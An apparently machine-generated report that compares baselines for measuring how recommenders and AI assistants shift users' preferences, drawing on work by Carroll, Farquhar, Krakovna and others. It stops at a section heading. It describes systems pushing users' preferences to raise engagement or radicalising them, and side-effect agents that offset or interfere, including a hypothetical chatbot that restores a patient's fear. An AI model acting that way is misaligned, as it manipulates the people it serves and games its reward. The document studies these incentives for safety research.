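# Natural baselines for preference change: principled or conventional?

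## What a preference baseline is and what would make one principled

A preference baseline is the course that a person's preferences take, or would have taken, under some condition used for comparison. Anyone who says that a technology has changed what people want is relying on a baseline, usually without naming it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a video app has made teenagers care more about politics. This could mean that they care more than they did last year, more than they would if the app did not exist, or more than they would if the same app sorted its videos differently. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. The problem is most acute for recommenders, which are systems that select the items a user sees, and for AI assistants that do a similar job, because the companies behind them could have made them behave differently. Researchers have proposed several baselines,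 often as accounts of how preferences would "naturally" develop. The subject of this report is whether any of these baselines is better justified than the others.

### Preferences, policies and shifts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Modelers represent these evaluations as numbers. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives each user at each moment a list of numbers that determines how much every item of content is worth to that user. The list changes as the user reads and clicks, and its path over time is the user's preference trajectory. In the model, this trajectory depends on the user's psychology and on the recommender's policy, a rule that selects the next set of items based on everything the user has seen and chosen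 so far. A different policy will usually produce a different trajectory. The induced shift is the difference between the trajectory under the recommender and the baseline trajectory.

Numbers of this kind leave out distinctions that no choice of baseline can recover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference (short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values), which can change in different directions. Someone may open more political news every week while coming to think less of politics as a way to spend a life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the changing quantity to represent a person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions, so a shift in it may mean only that the person has learned something.

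### Relative to what?

To say that an AI system influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, "one must answer the question 'relative to what?'" The point is older than recommenders and holds for causes of every kind. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put it this way: "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". In the model he sets out, each person *u* has two potential responses, Y_t(u) under a treatment *t* and Y_c(u) under a control *c*, and the effect of the treatment is

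Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Without a baseline, there is no effect to measure. In everyday speech we leave the baseline unstated, because "A causes B" tacitly compares A with "not A". This is harmless for a light switch, since there is only one way not to flick it. But there are many alternatives to a recommender. The company could offer no feed, a chronological feed, or a feed of random items.

Nobody can observe both responses in the same person, a further difficulty that Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Researchers get round this by assuming that some things stay constant, or by comparing averages across groups of people. Either way, they have to infer the baseline path of a person who used the system.

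### Two assistants and four baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters, because four candidate baselines give four different values at the end of a year. A number from 0 to 100 represents a user's interest in political content, and it starts at 50. After a year in which assistant A picks her news, the number is 60. If assistant B had picked it instead, the number would be 65.

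| Baseline | Interest after a year | Shift under A | Shift under B | Smaller shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (interest stays as it was) | 50 | +10 | +15 | A |
| No feed | 45 | +15 | +20 | A |
| Chronological feed | 55 | +5 | +10 | A |
| Random items | 70 | −10 | −5 | B |

Relative to the first three baselines, A has raised the user's interest in politics and is the less influential assistant. Relative to the fourth, random items, A has lowered that interest and B is the less influential assistant, although neither A nor the user is any different. In general, A has the smaller shift when the baseline ends below 62.5, the midpoint between 60 and 65, and B has the smaller shift when it ends above. If the baseline ends between 60 and 65, A has lowered interest and B has raised it. A company that sells B could therefore advertise it as the gentler product by choosing a baseline that ends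 above 62.5.

The gap between the assistants, however, is the same for any baseline *b*, since (65 − b) − (60 − b) = 5. This gap is B's effect relative to A, so a regulator who must choose between A and B, and who knows whether more political interest is welcome, doesn't need a baseline. The regulator does need one to work out how much A has influenced the user, or which assistant leaves people closer to how they would otherwise have been.

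The four baselines disagree so much partly because they remove different things. Kanwal and Tran separate what an AI system does from the interaction structure around it, meaning the way designers present information and frame options. The chronological and random feeds can keep that structure and replace only the selection rule. The no-feed baseline removes both, so in this example having a chronological feed rather than none accounts for ten points (55 against 45) before anyone ranks the items. The frozen baseline carries the first measurement forward, which matches what would have happened only if the user's interest would otherwise have stayed the same.

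### Three questions that run together

Disputes about baselines often mix up three questions: whether preferences have an unshaped state, whether a shift is a matter of fact once someone has fixed a baseline, and whether the shift is bad. Answering one does not settle the others.

The no-feed figure of 45 describes a person whose friends, family and television still influence her interest in politics. It represents the level of interest she would have ended up with without the feed, even though other things shaped that interest. Proving that every preference has been shaped by something would therefore not change any number in the table. But it would weaken the argument that the no-feed baseline deserves special authority because it reveals what she really wants.

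Once the parties agree on no feed as the baseline, A's +15 is as factual as any other difference between two quantities. It may be hard to establish, partly because, as Kanwal and Tran note, asking people about their preferences partly forms them. A study therefore has to ask both groups the same questions in the same way, and even then the questions may affect one group more than the other. But if two investigators use the same baseline and measure for the same person, and one reports +15 while the other reports +5, they cannot both be right.

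Neither the size nor the sign of a +15 shift determines whether it is bad. The same shift could occur in a citizen who starts paying attention to an election or in someone who can't stop using their phone. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A therapy chatbot that induces a shift of zero has not helped the patient, who ends up where he would have been without it.

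### Convention and principle

Several baselines are available, and perhaps only agreement singles one out. David Lewis gives the standard philosophical account of such agreement in *Convention* (1969), and on his account it need not be explicit. Lewis begins with coordination problems, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Each driver cares little whether she keeps left or right, as long as the others do the same.

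His full definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and everyone prefers general conformity so long as at least all but one conform. There must also be an incompatible rival regularity that everyone would prefer on the same terms if nearly everyone followed it, and this requirement makes conventions arbitrary. All of these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

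A choice between options can be arbitrary even if one is slightly better than the others. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes, and it became the habit for the original caller to ring back. Other rules "might have done almost as well", such as having the person called ring back, or the older of the two. The actual rule was still a convention, even though it had a slight advantage because the original caller might still remember the number.

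If auditors all compare recommenders with a chronological feed, they can compare their results with one another. That baseline is conventional if a no-feed baseline would have served them as well. A single laboratory might also stipulate a baseline, and "conventional" here covers that case too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henri Poincaré and Rudolf Carnap seem to have thought a lone thinker could stipulate a convention. Measuring a preference shift against a conventional baseline doesn't make the shift unreal, just as someone really owns her house even though her ownership depends on conventions of property.

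The analogy is imperfect because the makers of A and B, unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, care a great deal about which option is chosen. A looks gentler when compared with a chronological feed, and B looks gentler when compared with random items. Coordination is possible despite some conflict. Two people cut off on the telephone, for example, may each want the other to pay for the second call but still prefer paying to not talking. But a company may well prefer no common baseline to one that makes its competitor look better. Lewis's conditions then fail, and a shared baseline would have to come from bargaining or from a regulator's order.

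A principled baseline is one favoured over its rivals for a reason that does not presuppose the verdict. That reason can be moral, so a baseline can be both principled and value-laden. Suppose the user had picked the chronological feed when she signed up, and the company moved her to assistant A without asking. One reason to measure from 55 is that she was entitled to the feed she chose. This moral reason yields a moralised baseline, one that describes what ought to have happened. Yet it presupposes nothing about whether A's five points are harmful, and it would apply just as well had A lowered her interest. A conventional baseline, in turn, can have no moral content, as when a laboratory compares with random items rather than the most popular ones because its software already produces random lists.

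Many real cases will probably be partly principled and partly conventional. Philosophers such as Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees. For example, a good reason might rule out two of the four candidate baselines, leaving people to choose between the other two by agreement.

### Tests for a principled baseline

The reason for choosing a baseline has to favour it over its rivals. "This is how her interest would have developed without the company's ranking" supports the chronological feed, no feed and random items equally well, so it gives no reason to choose one of them over the others.

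The reason for choosing a baseline must also not be circular. If an auditor already believes that A makes people obsessive, and measures from 45 because that gives the largest number, the auditor learns nothing from the measurement. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders with "safe shifts", changes in preference that they "somewhat trust". This comparison is circular if they trust the shifts because they approve of the resulting preferences, since the distance from the baseline then only restates that approval. It is not circular if they trust the process because no company was steering it. They treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate a policy further, but it does not by itself show that the policy is bad.

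A principled baseline should give the same verdict however the same facts are described. When the company moves its user from a chronological feed to feed A, one engineer may say that it added ranking and another that it removed the ordering by time. A baseline defined as "what would have happened had the company done nothing" then depends on which feed counts as doing nothing. Lewis found the same problem in an example about telephone calls. If one person calls back and the other waits, they can be described as doing different things, or as doing the same thing by following the rule "call back if and only if you were the original caller". He remarks that, of the many descriptions of an action, "none has any compelling claim to primacy". People are also easily swayed by wording. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment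 when its results were given as survival rates rather than mortality rates, although the probabilities were identical.

A well-known example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues resembles this problem but is not an instance of it. An AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which he never wants to see now but would always want to see once converted. It seems obvious that the converted Bob's wishes should not count. But a different story with exactly the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, and the paper suggests that the formal structure alone may sometimes fail to identify the right standard. The two stories differ in their facts, however, so a reader can judge them differently without being confused. The example therefore counts against defending a baseline from the mathematics alone, but not against a moral reason that applies to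 one story and not the other.

Finally, a baseline has to be usable, meaning that someone can find out, at least roughly, where it ends. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal user with access to all content, the capacity to process it and full agency over how her own preferences develop. They gave this up as impractical, since no such user can ever supply data, and substituted a user who receives random items. That user is far easier to study but lacks the knowledge and control that gave the ideal much of its appeal. There is a milder conflict between usability and theory in the 2024 paper, which defines influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The paper describes this policy as hard to pin down in practice but useful for analysis. That is reasonable for theoretical work, but an auditor needs a figure for the baseline before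 she can tell whether A's shift is +5 or −10.

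## Random recommenders, default policies and frozen preferences as stand-ins for natural change

An auditor can quantify a baseline if it describes a system that someone can build or simulate. In 2022 two groups of researchers proposed such baselines to stand in for natural preference change. One group compared recommenders with a feed of random items, and the other compared them with what a trusted "default" policy would have done. Both also considered the simplest option, assuming that the user's preferences would have stayed the same. They tested these ideas on very small simulated recommenders, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The definitions have lasted better, and their problems do not depend on the size of the system.

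### A random feed in place of an omniscient user

Carroll and colleagues wanted a baseline because engagement, the usual measure of a recommender's success, does not account for preference change. A system that overwrote a user's tastes would score well as long as she kept clicking. They therefore chose some preference trajectories they were prepared to trust and measured how far a recommender departs from them.

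One trusted trajectory holds the user's initial preferences constant, a proposal the paper calls "very crude". The other is natural change, ideally that of an "omniscient" user. The paper replaces this ideal user with one who sees random slates (a slate is the list of items on offer at one moment), because a random feed at least removes the recommender's own agency. The paper also describes the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender at all.

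To measure departures, they take the items that a user picks under the recommender and value each one twice, once by the preferences she has developed and once by the preferences she would have had on the trusted path. If x_t is the item she picks at time t, u_t her preferences at that time, and n_t her preferences on the trusted path, the distance is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · n_t ],

where the dot product gives the worth of an item to someone with those preferences, and E stands for the average over chance.

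In the simulation, every item and every preference is a point on a circle, and an item's worth to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her preference. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preference from 130 to 270 degrees, and she picks an item at 270, which is now worth 1 to her. Under her initial preference, the item would have been worth −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from her initial preferences. If a random feed would have moved her to 80 degrees instead, the item would have been worth −0.98 to her there, so the step adds 1.98 to the distance from natural change.

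D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose the recommender has left a user at 130 degrees, a random feed would have taken her to 80, and she picks an item at 80. The item is worth 0.64 to her and would have been worth 1 on the trusted path, so D is −0.36, although her preferences are 50 degrees away from the baseline. The formula measures how much of the recommender's apparent success depends on having changed the user, not the size of the shift it caused. Penalising that dependence is sensible, but a policy can score zero while leaving people far from where they would otherwise have been.

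Carroll and colleagues then train a recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for each of the two distances. Write R for the worth of the chosen items by the user's current preferences, R_0 for their worth by her initial preferences, and R_rnd for their worth by the preferences a random feed would have given her. With penalty weights a and b, the objective is

R − a(R − R_0) − b(R − R_rnd) = (1 − a − b)R + aR_0 + bR_rnd.

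The experiment weights all three terms equally (a = b = 1/3). The system is therefore optimized to satisfy the woman's current preferences, the ones she had at the start, and the ones she would have developed with a random feed.

### What the simulation found

The simulated users' preferences started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable around 80 degrees and most predictable around 270. Predictable users yield more engagement, so both places attract preferences. The users also drifted by themselves towards tastes they expected future feeds to satisfy, following an economic model in which people partly choose their preferences.

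The researchers collected 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. They used 7,500 to train a model that predicts how preferences change, and the rest to check it. They also used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train recommenders to maximize total reward over many steps, and compared these with "myopic" recommenders that optimize only for the next click. The scores below come from what they call "oracle" training and evaluation, in which both the recommender and the evaluator have direct access to the true simulated users.

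| Worth of chosen items, judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning drove users towards 270 degrees and produced the highest engagement, but it scored below zero under both trusted trajectories. Adding the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05.

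The penalised system was trained to maximise this same sum of three equally weighted terms, so the rise shows that the training worked and that the trade-off was available in this environment. It can't show that the sum is a good measure of what users gain or lose. The same caution applies to the paper's headline comparison, in which the unpenalised system scores 35% worse than the myopic one, because that figure also comes from the sum.

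Under the penalised system, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The items that the system led users to choose suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

A real company would have to estimate these quantities, because it can't observe anyone's preferences directly. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same systems with their learned model, the penalised system still came out ahead, 14.87 to 8.91. But the model estimated the unpenalised system's score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08, and its random-feed score at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. So the estimates ranked the two systems correctly but got the signs of these two scores wrong. The estimates also relied on the assumption that the researchers know how people choose items given their preferences,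 although the method tolerated some error in that assumption.

The simulated users' preferences also drifted under the random feed, mostly towards 80 degrees, which is 50 degrees from where they began. Both 80 and 270 degrees attract preferences because the researchers designed the simulation that way. If 80 degrees counts as natural and 270 as manipulated, it is because users reach 80 under a random feed and 270 under a recommender that seeks engagement, not because either point is closer to what the users really want.

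### Natural tastes follow the catalogue

What a random slate contains depends on the catalogue it is drawn from. In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues spread the content evenly around the circle, so a random feed favoured no direction. A real catalogue contains whatever people have chosen to produce and upload, and a random feed shows users each kind of content in proportion to its share of that catalogue.

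A toy model shows how much this can matter. Let p be a user's interest in politics, from 0 to 1, and let x be the political share of the catalogue. At each step her interest moves a tenth of the way towards what she sees:

p ← p + 0.1(x − p).

Suppose a user's interest in politics starts at p = 0.5. Ten steps of random items move it to about 0.70 if the catalogue is 80% political, and to about 0.30 if the catalogue is 20% political. An actual recommender shows her half politics and half other things, so she stays at 0.5. Measured against the random feed, this recommender has lowered her interest by 0.20 in the first case and raised it by 0.20 in the second, even though it showed her the same proportions and left her at 0.5 both times. The measurements differ only because the rest of the catalogue, which she never saw, is different.

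People choose what they click, but in the choice model of Carroll and colleagues, those choices still depend on supply. The chance of picking a type of item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by a term for its appeal. If a political item appeals to the user twice as much as any other, politics makes up a third of her choices when it is 20% of the slate and eight ninths when it is 80%. The simulated users also expect later feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, which the model represents by cubing each item's share. If the current feed is 80% political and 20% something else, the user expects about 98% of the next feed to be political. This amplification doesn't show up when the catalogue is evenly spread.

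Drawing equally from every category would not help much, because the baseline would then depend on how an engineer has labelled the content. If the categories are politics and sport, politics gets half the feed. If someone divides sport into football, tennis and cricket, politics gets a quarter. This fails the requirement that a principled baseline give the same verdict however people describe the facts. Copies cause a similar problem. When nine people re-upload a video, a user on a random feed sees it ten times as often, but the omniscient user, who already had access to it, learns nothing. A chronological feed also reflects the proportions of what people post.

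The recommender also affects what is in the catalogue. People who make videos for a living make more of what it rewards, so after a few years a random draw from the catalogue will probably reflect those rewards. A random feed therefore removes the recommender's influence over which items a user sees, but not over which items exist.

The random feed is still useful. It is well defined once someone has fixed the catalogue and the method of drawing from it, and researchers can compare a recommender with it to measure how much the selection rule adds to the effect of the catalogue. But this difference doesn't measure how far someone has moved from her natural tastes.

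### Delicate state and the path-specific objective

The other 2022 proposal, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), tries to do without a list of good and bad preference changes. Its central idea is "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. The designers aim to remove any incentive for a recommender to get clicks by changing those beliefs, so that nobody has to write down which beliefs it should encourage.

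Roughly, the method scores each action by the reward it would bring if the action had no effect on the delicate state. Suppose a recommender must choose between a calm article and an inflammatory one. The user clicks the calm one with probability 0.6 and the inflammatory one with probability 0.5, but reading the inflammatory one makes her more excitable and raises her chance of clicking later from 0.6 to 0.9. An ordinary system adds the immediate and later probabilities and chooses the inflammatory article, by 1.4 to 1.2. The path-specific objective excludes the increase that comes from making her more excitable and keeps the later probability at its default of 0.6, so the calm article scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.1.

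Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, π the policy that the system will follow afterwards, and Z(ā) the course that the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The path-specific objective is then

U(π, a, Z(ā)) − U(π, ā, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward. The second term is the same for every a, so in practice the system maximises the first. As with Holland's definition of a causal effect, there is nothing to compute until someone supplies the alternative ā.

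The path-specific objective uses the baseline differently from the penalised objective. Carroll and colleagues penalise a system when engagement depends on preferences having moved away from the baseline. The path-specific objective lets preferences move any distance, provided that moving them does not raise the system's score. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects a reward of 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, or because the agent accidentally bumps into him, it takes the short path. An equivalent recommender would not try to radicalise anyone, but would cater to people who have become radical, including those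 it radicalised by accident.

Almost any baseline will remove the incentive, as long as the imagined course of preferences doesn't depend on the action the system is choosing. In the example of the two articles, replacing the default figure of 0.6 with 0.2 or 0.8 changes both totals by the same amount, so the calm article still wins.

The choice of default matters more when it determines which items will suit the imagined user. Suppose she clicks a political item with probability p and any other item with probability 1 − p, and the default is a random feed drawn from one of the two catalogues above. With the politics-heavy catalogue, she ends at p = 0.70, so training rewards a system for showing politics. With the other, she ends at p = 0.30, so training rewards it for showing anything else. Neither system has an incentive to change the user, but they would show her different items, which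 may well change her.

### What makes a default policy trustworthy

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the "natural" course of the delicate state. The policy baseline simulates what would have happened under a hypothetical default policy. The state baseline applies a rule for how preferences develop from one moment to the next, without simulating a policy. The fixed state assumes that preferences don't change. The last two are fallbacks. A state baseline works if the designers know how preferences tend to evolve naturally, and a fixed state works if they expect little change.

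The state baseline assumes the account of natural preference change that it was supposed to provide, and modellers have filled the gap with incompatible rules. In their own experiment, Farquhar and colleagues assume that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), which models how opinions drift on social networks, instead assumes that people return towards their "innate preferences" when they consume less recommended content. Left alone, a football fan becomes keener under the first rule, but under the second he returns towards his level of interest before the feed influenced him. Either rule is a reasonable assumption for a model, but an auditor who adopted one would be deciding in advance what counts as natural.

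Farquhar and colleagues call the policy baseline "the most principled solution". They seem to mean that it calculates the quantity in the definition directly, while the other two approximate it. They also say that the default policy should be trustworthy, and the case for this baseline depends mostly on that condition.

A principled baseline has to avoid a circular justification. If a designer trusts a policy because of the preferences it leads people to have, she must already know which preferences are good, but the method exists because nobody can specify that for delicate states.

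Alternatively, she might trust a policy because it has no motive. This seems to be the working idea, since the default policy in the recommendation experiment picks article types uniformly at random. The reasoning isn't circular, but it assumes that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They concede that stability seems hard to prove, while a single example can disprove it. For instance, the most interesting article for someone with a given outlook might also be the one most likely to radicalise that person, and a system designed only to recommend interesting articles would then do harm unintentionally.

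Their experiment uses an environment that is not stable in this sense. They reused a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more loyal to the service. Small neural networks pick the articles, and copies of the best networks periodically replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to try to influence their loyalty.

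All three baselines slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with accuracy close to that of the ordinary system, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Since the three assume quite different courses of natural change, this is some evidence that the choice of baseline matters little when the aim is only to remove an incentive. However, this evidence comes from one simulation in which all users changed in the same way.

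Preferences still drifted under every variant, even a random policy that learned nothing, because users grew fonder of whatever it happened to show them. Accurate systems caused more drift than this regardless of their incentives, because they showed people the same topic more often. Farquhar and colleagues used the policy baseline to guide training but measured drift from users' initial preferences, which amounts to a frozen-preference baseline. By that measure, the supposedly trustworthy default also changes people. If they had measured from the random policy instead, its drift would have been zero by definition.

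They could not settle which measure was right. In the ice-cream example they had written down an ideal score that penalised pushing, but they offered none for the recommender because "we do not really understand what desirable behaviour for user preferences would be". This fits the method's purpose, which was to manage without such knowledge, but it means the experiment can show that preferences drifted less without showing that users were better off.

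Real platforms add a difficulty that neither simulation faced. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live recommender in which a campaign temporarily raised the scores of one category of content. After the campaign ended, users' feeds still had a different mix of items, with a broader range of entertainment. This is consistent with the system having updated its estimate of users' preferences from their responses to the campaign. The experiment did not test either 2022 method, but it suggests that a platform couldn't estimate a random baseline just by temporarily adding random items to ordinary feeds, because clicks on those items would change later recommendations. The platform would need a separate group of users and would have to keep their data away from the system under test.

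### Frozen preferences

Freezing preferences avoids most of these complications because it needs no catalogue, default policy or theory of how tastes develop. A company records what a user likes today and treats any later difference as a departure from that baseline.

One objection to freezing preferences is that people's preferences change for good reasons, and a system that holds people to their old ones gets in the way. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, saying they do not want a recommender that actively tries to keep users as they were. Such changes are also ordinary. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents are unusually sensitive to novelty and their peers' approval, and that older adults give more weight to close relationships. If the baseline were a person's preferences at fifteen, growing up would count as an induced shift. Kanwal and Tran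 also cite evidence that hunger and arousal alter how much people want immediate rewards, so even the time of day when the company takes its snapshot could affect the result.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue, against both methods of 2022, that a shift in preferences can be welcome even when the recommender caused it. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on a cuisine. A recommender that won him over with recipes would give him what he wanted, yet it would move him away from his frozen preferences and very likely from those he would have had on a random feed. Ashton and Franklin conclude that designers must learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. They admit that this may not end manipulation, because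 a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences too. The mushroom case shows that a departure from the starting point need not be a harm, but it leaves open whether a person's endorsement can replace a baseline altogether.

The objection is weaker against the fixed state in Farquhar and colleagues' method. The designers freeze the preferences of an imaginary user, which they use to score the system's actions, while the real user's preferences may change. Their general method also takes the fixed value from the state at the moment of decision, so the imaginary user can be updated to match the real one each time the system makes a new choice. Freezing does more harm when it is part of a penalty, or when nobody updates the frozen preferences.

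Another difficulty, which Carroll and colleagues raise in an appendix, is that users in any real dataset have already been exposed to earlier policies, which may have pushed their preferences to extremes. They note that predicting forward from today will miss harm that has already happened. If a system has made someone obsessive over two years, freezing her preferences today makes the obsession the baseline, and a new system that helped her out of it would be judged manipulative.

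Their answer is to "turn back time". One model uses a user's later choices to estimate her preferences when she joined, and another simulates how those preferences would have changed under a different policy. In their tests this worked less well than ordinary prediction, partly because it requires estimates for a policy absent from the training data. It also recovers only her preferences, not the rest of the internal state that drives them, such as her expectations about future feeds. Even a perfect reconstruction would go back only to the day she joined this platform. She might have spent years on others by then, and nothing in the method justifies treating her first login as the starting point.

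The most developed case against freezing is about what happens when the world moves on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values from the past. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's model of them, and E the values that would serve her best in current social conditions. At each step M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user moves a fraction α towards M, because the assistant influences her, and a fraction w towards E, because she learns from experience. If conditions change at a steady speed v, a single user ends up trailing behind them by

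v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the simulations' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user lags behind conditions by 40 steps' worth of change. Without the assistant's influence, she would lag by 20. If the assistant updates its model ten times more slowly, the lag rises to 220. If the model is fully frozen (λ = 0), the lag never settles, so the formula no longer applies. With α and w unchanged, the user then moves only a third as far as conditions do, and falls further behind for as long as conditions keep moving.

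Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. They prove that in their model the total error always grows with α, the strength of the assistant's pull. In simulations of sudden change, populations with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly from a large shock, while those with a strong one (α = 0.5) stayed stuck. People in the model stop using an assistant only when it misjudges their values, and under steady change the size of that misjudgement does not depend on α, so user and assistant can fall behind together without the user noticing. The pull also slows institutions if they follow public opinion. They connect this with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. They argue that an assistant that learns only from history gives the future selves no weight.

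How strongly this counts against frozen baselines depends on two assumptions. One is that a faithful assistant pulls people back towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues cite good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds, but it doesn't show that the change is towards earlier values. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, for instance, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, which moved them away from what they had believed before.

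The other assumption is E, the values that best fit current conditions. The model counts any distance from E as lost utility. Its proposed remedy is an assistant that holds the user to her earlier values less firmly when she has fallen behind, which works only if the assistant can tell how far she is from E. Somebody would have to decide what E is, and the frozen baseline was attractive because it seemed to avoid that decision. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions, and they accept that resisting a social process can be a moral duty. But if a woman kept defending an unpopular minority as opinion turned against it, their model would count her as maladapted, even though an assistant that held her to last year's values would be helping her and perhaps the minority.

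## The absence of the system as the baseline

One possible baseline is the path a person's preferences would have taken without the system. It lets preferences change without anyone having to decide where they should end up. Most people probably have this comparison in mind when they say that an app has changed somebody. Carroll and colleagues formalized the idea in 2024. Researchers had already tried it on a simpler problem, how to stop a robot from breaking things, and the difficulties they met also arise with preferences.

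### Side effects and three baselines

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room full of vases. Its designers want the vases to survive, but they can't list everything else in the room that should survive too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a general remedy, which is to penalise the robot for any departure from some baseline state of the world. At each step it receives

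r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines on small simulated grids.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the world. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With two of the three distance measures, an agent penalised for departing from this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. The third measure avoided this only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues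 call this behaviour interference. Freezing a person's preferences applies the same baseline to her, and gives a recommender the same reason to stop her from outgrowing her tastes.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. In another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent can keep losing points for it at every step. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. A therapy chatbot with the same incentive would help a patient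 over his fear of flying, collect its reward, and then bring the fear back, because he would still have had it without the chatbot.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. Because some effects are delayed, such as a vase breaking only when it reaches the end of the belt, Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures that would follow from the action and from inaction if the agent did nothing from then on. This baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting.

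This baseline still depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that it is hard to define such a default for every task. A companion chatbot could raise the same problem with a user who depends on it. If the baseline is the chatbot going silent tonight, and that would leave her distraught, then replies that upset her just as much count as causing no distress.

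### Influence as any departure from inaction

Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. The rule for change then covers the person as well as the world:

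T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The result is a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Its main novelty is that two versions of the same person can assign different rewards to the same step, even if one of them will never experience it.

The model also includes an inaction policy, π_noop. The course that θ takes under this policy is the person's "natural reward evolution". Because chance may play a part, it is a probability distribution over paths, written P(ξ^θ | π_noop), where ξ^θ is a path of cognitive states. A policy π influences the person if

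P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

Under this definition, any difference counts, however small, even if the system doesn't aim at it. Suppose designers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Carroll and colleagues say that this reward creates an incentive for influence if the random actions happen to move people off the natural path. The definition therefore covers the accidental drift that Farquhar and colleagues' method allows.

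"Natural" here means nothing more than "under inaction", so it includes whatever friends and family do to a person's preferences.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

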